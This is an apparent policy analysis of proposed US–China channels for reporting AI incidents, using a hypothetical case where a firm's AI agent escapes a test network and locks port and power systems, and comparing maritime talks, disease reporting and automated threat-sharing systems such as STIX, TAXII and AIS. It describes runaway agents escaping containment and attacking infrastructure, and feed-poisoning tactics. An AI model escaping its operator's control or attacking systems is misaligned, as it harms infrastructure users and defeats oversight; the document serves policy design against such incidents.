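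Someone also has to decide when to alert the US and Chinese leaders. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly. For most other incidents, involving them would slow the exchange and make it political.

### The maritime consultations as a model

Karson Elmgren, the Karson of Karson and Koh, has also helped to propose a larger body. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with four jobs:

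1. agreeing definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
2. exchanging information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
3. writing the procedures for notifying each other;
4. meeting after an incident to review it.

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives, and civilian and military cybersecurity staff. The two governments would introduce the parts in phases.

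Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It is not a hotline, and it did not stop an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter from colliding near Hainan in 2001, but five months later the two militaries held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam to discuss how to avoid another collision. The talks broke down in 2020 and 2022 but resumed in 2024. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments see some value in them.

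The maritime comparison works better for reviewing incidents than for reporting them. After a collision at sea, each navy knows its own ship and can order the captain to explain what happened. After an AI incident, a government may not know whose agent was involved, and the agent probably belongs to a company. That is presumably why Godek and Elmgren want industry representatives to take part, which the maritime talks never needed.

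Karson and Koh want civilians to run the notification channel, whereas Godek and Elmgren include the military in their structure and would adapt the defence telephone link to military AI in the physical world. Separate subgroups might let Beijing suspend only the military one, but this is untested. For now, the notification channel is probably safer outside the larger structure.

### Red lines and a line between militaries

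In their dialogue between American and Chinese experts, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang start with the most dangerous cases. They propose red lines, such as Sisson's rule that only humans may start certain AI-enabled attacks, along with a shared definition of human control and a hotline between the two militaries.

An agreed definition of human control would be useful because both governments have endorsed the idea in public without explaining it. It could mean that a person approves every action, that a person watches and can stop the system, or only that a person chose the target at the start. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six human decisions in each GTG-1002 campaign, which would satisfy a loose definition but not a strict one. Without an agreed meaning, the commitment that Bessent reported from Shenzhen rules out very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the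 limits are clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

Governments also need somewhere to complain when they think a rival has crossed a red line. Karson and Koh want to keep accusations out of their channel, so a civilian channel for technical facts and a military line for red lines would complement each other. The military line would share the defence link's problem of refused calls, which the promised memorandum may or may not reduce.

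### A notification for Halvia

This short form of fifteen fields shows what such a channel could carry. The middle column gives Halvia's entries at 03:10, one hour after the first system locked. The last column shows the notice Torrin would send at the same moment if a security firm there had already noticed that its agent had escaped.

| Field | Halvia | Torrin, if the firm has caught its agent |
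|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 1, Sunday 03:10 | 1, Sunday 03:10 |
| Real or exercise | Real | Real |
| Sender | Duty officer, national emergency response team | Duty officer, on behalf of a private firm |
| What happened | Systems locked at four ports and one electricity company since 02:10 | An AI agent left a test network at about 02:00 |
| Danger to life | None known, still checking power supply to hospitals | Blank |
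| Technical traces | File fingerprints, six server addresses | Eight server addresses |
| Is an AI system involved? | Unknown, but it got in a different way each time | Yes |
| Model and its provider | Blank | Known, possibly withheld |
| Operator | Blank | The firm |
| Operator's instructions | Blank | To attack a mock network |
| Has it stopped? | No | The firm has shut down its own servers, but copies may be running elsewhere |
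| How to stop it | Blank | Block the eight addresses |
| Request | Confirm receipt, preserve the servers' records, disconnect the servers | Send a list of the machines affected |
| Sender's own measures | Cutting network links with Torrin temporarily, no new orders to the navy | The firm has suspended all its agents |
| Next update | 04:10 | 04:10 |

Halvia can complete ten of the fifteen fields in the first hour. The other five concern the AI system, its model, its operator, the operator's instructions and how to stop it. So Halvia can describe the incident but cannot establish that it is an AI incident. If the channel accepts only confirmed AI incidents, Halvia's duty officer has no right to use it at 03:10.

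In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of accidental, unauthorised and other unexplained incidents that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A government therefore does not need to know the cause of an incident before it sends a message. The AI channel could similarly accept reports of any unexplained incident that might involve an AI system.

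Torrin's notice would be far more useful than Halvia's because it includes a way to stop the agent. But it depends on the firm noticing in time, and OpenAI took nine days to notice after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The "operator" field could easily cause a dispute. A simple rule would let a government fill it in only for companies or agencies under its own jurisdiction. Halvia would leave it blank even if it suspected who the operator was, and Torrin could name its own firm without appearing to respond to an accusation.

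The form also needs deadlines. The rules for the US–China defence link allow 24 hours just to accept a call. For Halvia, a confirmation within 15 minutes and hourly updates would be much more useful, even if Torrin could at first report only that it was still looking. These numbers are guesses, and two governments could adjust them after a few exercises.

### Hostile acts and the missing judgement

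Read literally, Karson and Koh's exclusion of hostile state acts applies only once someone has attributed the incident. Until then, a port failure of unknown origin stays inside the channel, and Halvia can send its form while it still suspects Torrin's army. This reading answers the possible objection that the exclusion requires a judgement nobody can make in the first hour.

That answers the objection for the first hour but leaves a problem for the following weeks. Suppose Washington reports an intrusion through the AI channel, later concludes that a Chinese military unit was behind it, and announces that it is moving the case elsewhere. Moving the case is itself an accusation, and Beijing might respond by closing the channel. It would be better to keep the technical exchange about each incident open until the damage stops, whatever diplomats are saying on another line. Beijing might still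 leave the channel, but Washington would not have given it a procedural reason by moving the case.

A government that ordered an attack could also use the channel to report it falsely as the work of a runaway agent. Lying on the form is at least riskier than denying the attack by telephone, because the form has fields for instructions and server addresses, which Halvia can keep and check.

### What a notice gives away

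If one country reports that an agent escaped from a test, its rival also learns what the agent can do. McGuire points out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead. In September Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, of using its models' outputs without permission to improve their own. Moonshot has denied that its latest model's gains came from this. American officials will be reluctant to send Beijing descriptions of Anthropic's models.

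The reporting burden may also be unequal. The best-documented intrusions by runaway agents in 2026 all came from American companies, so Washington would probably have had more to report. Karson and Koh want the channel to give neither government an advantage, but if reporting is voluntary, one government can gain an advantage without breaking any rule by keeping quiet about its accidents while the other reports its own.

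The most useful facts in the form are not very secret. Halvia needs to know which addresses to block, not how the firm trained the model or even which model it was. OpenAI and its outside investigators published more about the Hugging Face agents than any crisis notice would contain. As the victim, Halvia may give away more by reporting. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. They could start by agreeing which fields either government may leave blank without giving a reason.

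### Companies, and machines in other countries

Governments run few of the AI systems the channel covers. Triolo argues convincingly that both governments would first have to require their companies to report incidents, and Karson and Koh themselves call the reporting arrangements in both countries underdeveloped. Beijing has at least begun to plan, and its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. But a plan does not guarantee that a Chinese company would tell the government about an escaped AI agent within hours.

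This is harder when Chinese companies run agents on computers abroad. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. If an agent running in one of these attacked an American target, the victim would trace the attack to a third country, whose officials might never have heard of the agent. Beijing could order the company to explain itself but might not be able to seize the machines. Beijing would still be the right place to send a form, even though the attack would appear to have come from elsewhere.

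Karson and Koh respond that waiting for mature domestic reporting would take too long, while the channel takes little to set up. The sample form partly supports them. A victim can send the form's ten fields without help from any AI company, which may prompt the other government to start questioning its companies. But without company reporting, the entries in Torrin's column will usually arrive days or weeks late.

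### Reporting incidents the way countries report disease

Berkowitz reports that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Disease reporting may be a closer match, and Karson and Koh list public health among the fields they draw lessons from. An outbreak, like an escaped AI agent, usually starts outside government and may cross a border before anybody knows its cause.

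Under the International Health Regulations, each country names an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. The country has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 to notify the WHO if the event qualifies. An event qualifies if at least two of these are true: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

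None of these questions concerns who or what caused the event. In an AI version, states could ask whether the harm is serious, whether the event is unusual and whether it has crossed or might cross a border. Halvia could answer yes to all three by 02:30, without knowing whether an AI agent or an army was responsible. An intrusion into nuclear command systems could go on the list of events that always require a message.

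The deadlines are far too slow for Halvia, but governments could shorten them. A more serious difference is that the WHO can ask a government to confirm reports from other sources. At the end of 2019 it learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a public notice by the city's health commission. It asked Beijing for details on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, although the rules call for an initial reply within 24 hours. The United States and China have no such body for AI, and neither is likely to accept one, so the victim would have to ask for confirmation itself.

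Disease reporting also shows that a country can suffer for reporting promptly. After South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that admits one of its companies has lost control of an AI agent might similarly expect others to cut its network links or impose sanctions. Washington and Beijing could reduce that fear by promising not to impose sanctions over an accident that the other reports quickly, though the promise would also protect a government that falsely claimed an accident.

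## Automated threat sharing as a model for faster interstate channels

Much of what Halvia has to tell Torrin in the first hour is a list of file fingerprints and server addresses, which needs no translation. Companies and friendly governments already exchange such lists automatically, in a fixed format that software can act on without a person reading it. Rivals could send some of their messages the same way, in seconds. The American experience suggests that building such a system would be easier than getting participants to keep using it.

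### From a trace to a block

Automated threat sharing relies mainly on STIX, a format for describing threats, and TAXII, a protocol for sending those descriptions between computers. The protocol's current version is *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), published by OASIS, an international standards body.

The process starts when somebody observes a trace. Suppose Halvia's monitoring software notices that every locked machine at the first port had connected to the same unfamiliar server. It writes a STIX record called an indicator, which looks roughly like this once simplified (real records have a stricter syntax and long identification codes):

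```
type:         indicator
name:         Server sending commands to port malware
pattern:      [ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.25']
created:      Sunday 02:24
valid_from:   Sunday 02:10
valid_until:  Monday 02:10
confidence:   85
marking:      TLP:AMBER
revoked:      false
```

Software acts on the pattern, which here matches any traffic to or from the address. The confidence figure, from 0 to 100, is how sure Halvia is that the record is correct. The record expires after a day because attackers abandon servers and innocent customers then rent them. If Halvia finds a mistake in the record, it sends a new version with "revoked" set to true.

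The marking limits who may see the record. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of colour labels that security teams use by convention. Amber lets the receiving organisation share the record only with its own staff and clients who need it, so Torrin's emergency response team could show it to the hosting company but not to a newspaper. Red would restrict it to its direct recipients, and clear would let anyone publish it.

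Halvia's computer then sends the record over an encrypted connection to a TAXII server, which replies with the number of records it accepted and rejected. The server keeps records in collections, each open to particular members. Members' computers check it for new records at intervals, so the delay depends mainly on how often they check. OASIS notes that TAXII can carry material other than STIX, so two governments could send an AI incident form by the same route.

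The receiver's software scores the record, typically by combining the sender's confidence with the sender's past accuracy and the receiver's own logs. It might block the address if the score is high, pass the record to an analyst if it is middling, and store it if it is low. The sensible threshold for blocking is *F*/(*F* + *H*), where *H* is the harm from leaving a hostile address open and *F* is the harm from blocking an innocent one. The reasoning is the same as for rejecting a claim of accident. If *H* is 10 and the address belongs to a rented server that Halvia's ports never use, *F* might be 0.5, and a 5 percent chance that the address is hostile would justify a block. If a hospital's suppliers share the address and *F* is 40, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

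### The American programme

The best-documented system of this kind is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016. Membership is free and voluntary. According to CISA, members include companies, federal, state and local agencies, and foreign partners. AIS hides the contributor's identity, and its software checks for personal data and holds doubtful records for a human reviewer.

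The table gives the size of AIS from 2020. Its figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department.

| Year | Members | Records shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

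The inspector general had investigated the collapse in an earlier audit published in September 2024. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* attributes the fall in volume mainly to one federal agency that stopped contributing. The agency, which the auditors did not name, had security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA had no strategy for recruiting members, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS and did not explain why. At least one major organisation learned of the programme only through its own research. CISA also could not tell the auditors what AIS cost.

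According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the missing contributor was a federal partner that shared about 9 million indicators in 2021. Another federal partner took over its role under a defence law, and the figure for 2022 was 16,697.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on one member, a private security platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of that year's records in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies, more than 4 million in each. The yearly total includes both collections, so most of its records probably count twice. Without this member, AIS would have carried about 1.5 million records in 2024.

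SANS argues that volume is the wrong measure because an indicator with some explanation of the threat is worth more than a bare address. The evidence mostly supports this. Membership and volume grew in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in the quality of the information. Users told CISA that volume bothered them less than the difficulty of finding records relevant to their industry. CISA has written that it prioritized speed at first, and that users now want context and precision as well. Since 2022 it has attached an opinion score to each record so that members can filter out likely false alarms.

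The auditors counted members and records but not the attacks prevented, so their figures can't show whether AIS protects anybody. In the 2025 audit, the private members who replied called AIS useful, but they were only ten of the 135 the auditors approached.

CISA told the inspector general in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close AIS, which costs about $1 million a month. It intends to merge AIS into a new platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. HigherGov's *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform* lists a forecast contract of $50 million to $100 million, with an award expected around April 2026. In a strategy published in October 2026, CISA also committed to start reviewing its core services within 60 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*.

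### The law that protects sharers

American companies that share threat data risk lawsuits, including antitrust suits if they share with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them when they send indicators to the federal government or each other. The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. It lapsed again early in 2026 before Congress extended it to 30 September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A further stopgap extends it to 11 December 2026.

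Most of Congress seems to want a long renewal. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

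The lapses seem to have done less damage than companies feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Companies that already trust one another apparently keep sharing without a settled law. New projects are more vulnerable to a lapse. Industry associations say that Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse that uses AI to find and fix software flaws quickly, depends on the act.

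### MISP, the EU and NATO

Many response teams in Europe use MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military in 2011. Luxembourg's response centre now leads its development, and NATO technicians helped build it. Each MISP member can run its own copy, whereas one government controls the AIS hub. Members decide whether each record stays in-house, goes to one community, spreads to connected communities or reaches only a named group. Other members can report seeing the same trace, and a record becomes more credible as more of them confirm it.

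The EU's response teams exchanged information through their own network during WannaCry and NotPetya. In February 2016, the response team for the EU's institutions signed an agreement with its NATO counterpart to exchange technical information. Outsiders can't easily compare these arrangements with AIS because the members keep most of their traffic private. But the members are allies and partners, and they can usually call one another when a record looks wrong.

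MISP's structure would suit rivals better than AIS's because neither state would rely on a server in the other's capital. Halvia and Torrin could each run a server and let the other read one collection on it. Each would sign its records with keys that officials had exchanged in person, as in the CATALINK design.

### Which messages software could send

The table compares such a feed with the fast telephone call, which took about three hours from the first damage to a useful reply. The comparison assumes that Halvia's technicians recognise the attack as serious at 02:30 and that an engineer is on duty in Torrin.

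| Message | Who releases it | Arrives by call | Arrives by feed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Software | 03:10, when somebody answers | 02:31 | 39 minutes |
| Traces | Software | 03:25 | 02:31 | 54 minutes |
| Request to stop traffic, and action on it | Software asks, Torrin's engineer approves | 03:55 at the earliest | 02:45 | 70 minutes |
| "Not authorised by us", about the sender's own agent | The operator's alarm | 05:15 | Within minutes of the alarm | Up to three hours |
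| Blame, threats, apologies, statements about the navy | A minister or senior official | As before | As before | None |

The feed is most useful when nobody answers the phone. If Halvia's engineer calls his counterpart at 02:30 and gets through, the feed saves only a few minutes on the traces and prevents the errors that two tired people make when they read out 64-character file fingerprints.

A receipt should be easy to agree on. It shows only that a machine has the message, so it should not indicate whether a person has read it. A second receipt, sent when the duty engineer opens the record, would show Halvia that a person has opened it.

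The request to stop traffic needs more care, because it gives a rival some control over Torrin's network. If Torrin's software obeyed every request, Halvia could shut down Torrin's tax office. The two governments could limit automatic compliance to disconnecting rented servers without wiping their disks, so that the records survive. Torrin's engineer could refuse any request. If Torrin were guilty, it would presumably refuse, or comply and continue from elsewhere, but Halvia's technicians would see within minutes which it had done.

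Torrin could attach the "not authorised by us" flag to Halvia's list of servers as a denial. To do this truthfully, software would have to check the list against a register of Torrin's secret operations. Halvia could then look for those operations by sending thousands of addresses and noting which came back without the flag. Torrin's intelligence service would never allow that, so the software would flag everything, making the flag meaningless. A person should make any such denial and state whom it covers.

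Torrin could instead attach the flag to its own traces, as a warning that an agent belonging to one of its companies had escaped. Halvia would have good reason to believe the warning because it is an admission. Software could send it without consulting anyone if the company and its government had agreed to this in advance. If an alarm had sounded when the agent left its test network at 02:00, Halvia would have had the addresses ten minutes before the first port failed. This is the only message in the table that could prevent the damage. But it requires a working alarm, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

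Assigning blame requires judgements about people and governments that technicians can seldom make in an hour. A threat commits a government to an act, and an automated threat might commit it to something no minister had considered. A government that apologises accepts responsibility, which has legal consequences, and an automated apology would mean little. A person also needs to make any statement that the navy has no new orders, since it has to stay true after Halvia sends it.

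### What a rival could do with the feed

Each report Halvia sends reveals something it can detect, so a continuous feed would reveal far more about the gaps in its defences than a single message would. Suppose Torrin's hackers try 100 minor intrusions, each from a new address and with a different method, and 30 of the addresses appear in Halvia's feed within the hour. Torrin now knows that the other 70 methods may have gone unnoticed. Halvia can reduce this risk by reporting only attacks whose effects are already visible, such as locked machines, and by leaving out a random share of those.

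CISA officials told the auditors that federal agencies tend to be reluctant to share incident data over machine-to-machine connections, and that some would share only with other federal agencies. If agencies of one government hold back from one another, rival states will probably share very little beyond data on ordinary crime.

**Poisoning.** A rival could put innocent addresses into the feed so that the receiver's own software cuts them off. Signing doesn't prevent this, because a genuine sender can still lie. A third party could also do it through an honest sender. For example, the people attacking Halvia could program their malware to contact the main hospital in Torrin every few minutes. Halvia's software would mistakenly report the hospital's address as a threat, and Torrin's software would disconnect the hospital.

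MISP has a partial defence, lists of well-known innocent addresses that trigger a warning when somebody reports one. Torrin could add its hospitals, banks and power companies to such a list and require a person's approval before blocking any of them. The software could also require evidence from Torrin's own logs before it acts, for example that the server has been sending commands to Halvia's ports. That would slow the response a little but make poisoning much harder.

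Blocking an address can be the wrong response even when the trace is correct. The web address that stopped WannaCry could easily have been mistaken for a criminal's command server, and software that blocked it would have let the encryption go ahead.

The public AIS collection grew by about 13,600 records a day in 2024. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand, a member that automatically blocked everything in it would cut off about 14 innocent addresses a day. Receivers that act on one feed at the same moment would all make the same mistake, a risk familiar from the CrowdStrike outage.

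Rate limits and reversible actions would help. Torrin's software might disconnect no more than ten servers an hour and reconnect each one after an hour unless an engineer confirms the block. Halvia's six servers would fit within the limit, and the software would disconnect only ten servers from a forged list of 5,000 in the first hour. A patient attacker could still cut off 240 servers a day, so there should be a daily limit too. The existing formats support part of this through expiry times and the "revoked" field. AIS already uses human release for personal data, with software passing most records and holding the doubtful ones for a person.

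A STIX indicator has no field for the sender's own intentions or responsibility. CPAN Cover, a site that tests open-source software, lists the 23 possible fields. A reader in a hurry might mistake "confidence: 85", which concerns only the address, for a judgement about Torrin. Other kinds of STIX record let a sender describe a suspected attacker's goals, but those descriptions are the sender's opinion of somebody else.

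Two governments could use the format's extensions to add a field for their own intent, but Torrin could enter a false statement there as easily as a true one.

A daily feed can also alarm the other side when it fails. If Torrin's server goes down during a crisis, Halvia may suspect that Torrin has cut the feed to hide something. Sending a test record every ten minutes would expose most faults within minutes, but it couldn't show whether somebody had caused one on purpose.

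AI agents also reduce the value of the feed. Halvia's attacker got into each target differently, so a fingerprint from the first port might not have protected the second. The server addresses were more useful because every infected machine depended on them, but an agent that rented new servers every few minutes would make those addresses obsolete too. Daniel wants the American law to cover new kinds of information, such as traces of distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by collecting its answers.

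### Whether any rivals share this way

No pair of rival states is publicly known to exchange threat data machine to machine. The 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia came closest, with its plan for regular exchanges between response teams. The American law's protections do not cover sharing with a foreign power, so an American company that sent threat data directly to the Chinese government would do so at its own risk.

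Rivals already share threat data indirectly. Shadowserver, the private foundation that set up the first Conficker mailing list, sends national response teams in most of the world free daily reports on infected machines in their own networks, without accusing anyone. Halvia and Torrin could start the same way, by sending each other lists of machines infected with ordinary criminal malware. Each would learn how often the other's records were right before letting its software act on them.

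They would also find out whether the feed still worked at 02:30 on a Sunday. If it did, and Torrin's engineer approved the request at 02:45, Halvia's ministers would still not know at 03:00 who had attacked the ports, but the six servers they were considering knocking out would already have been offline for 15 minutes.
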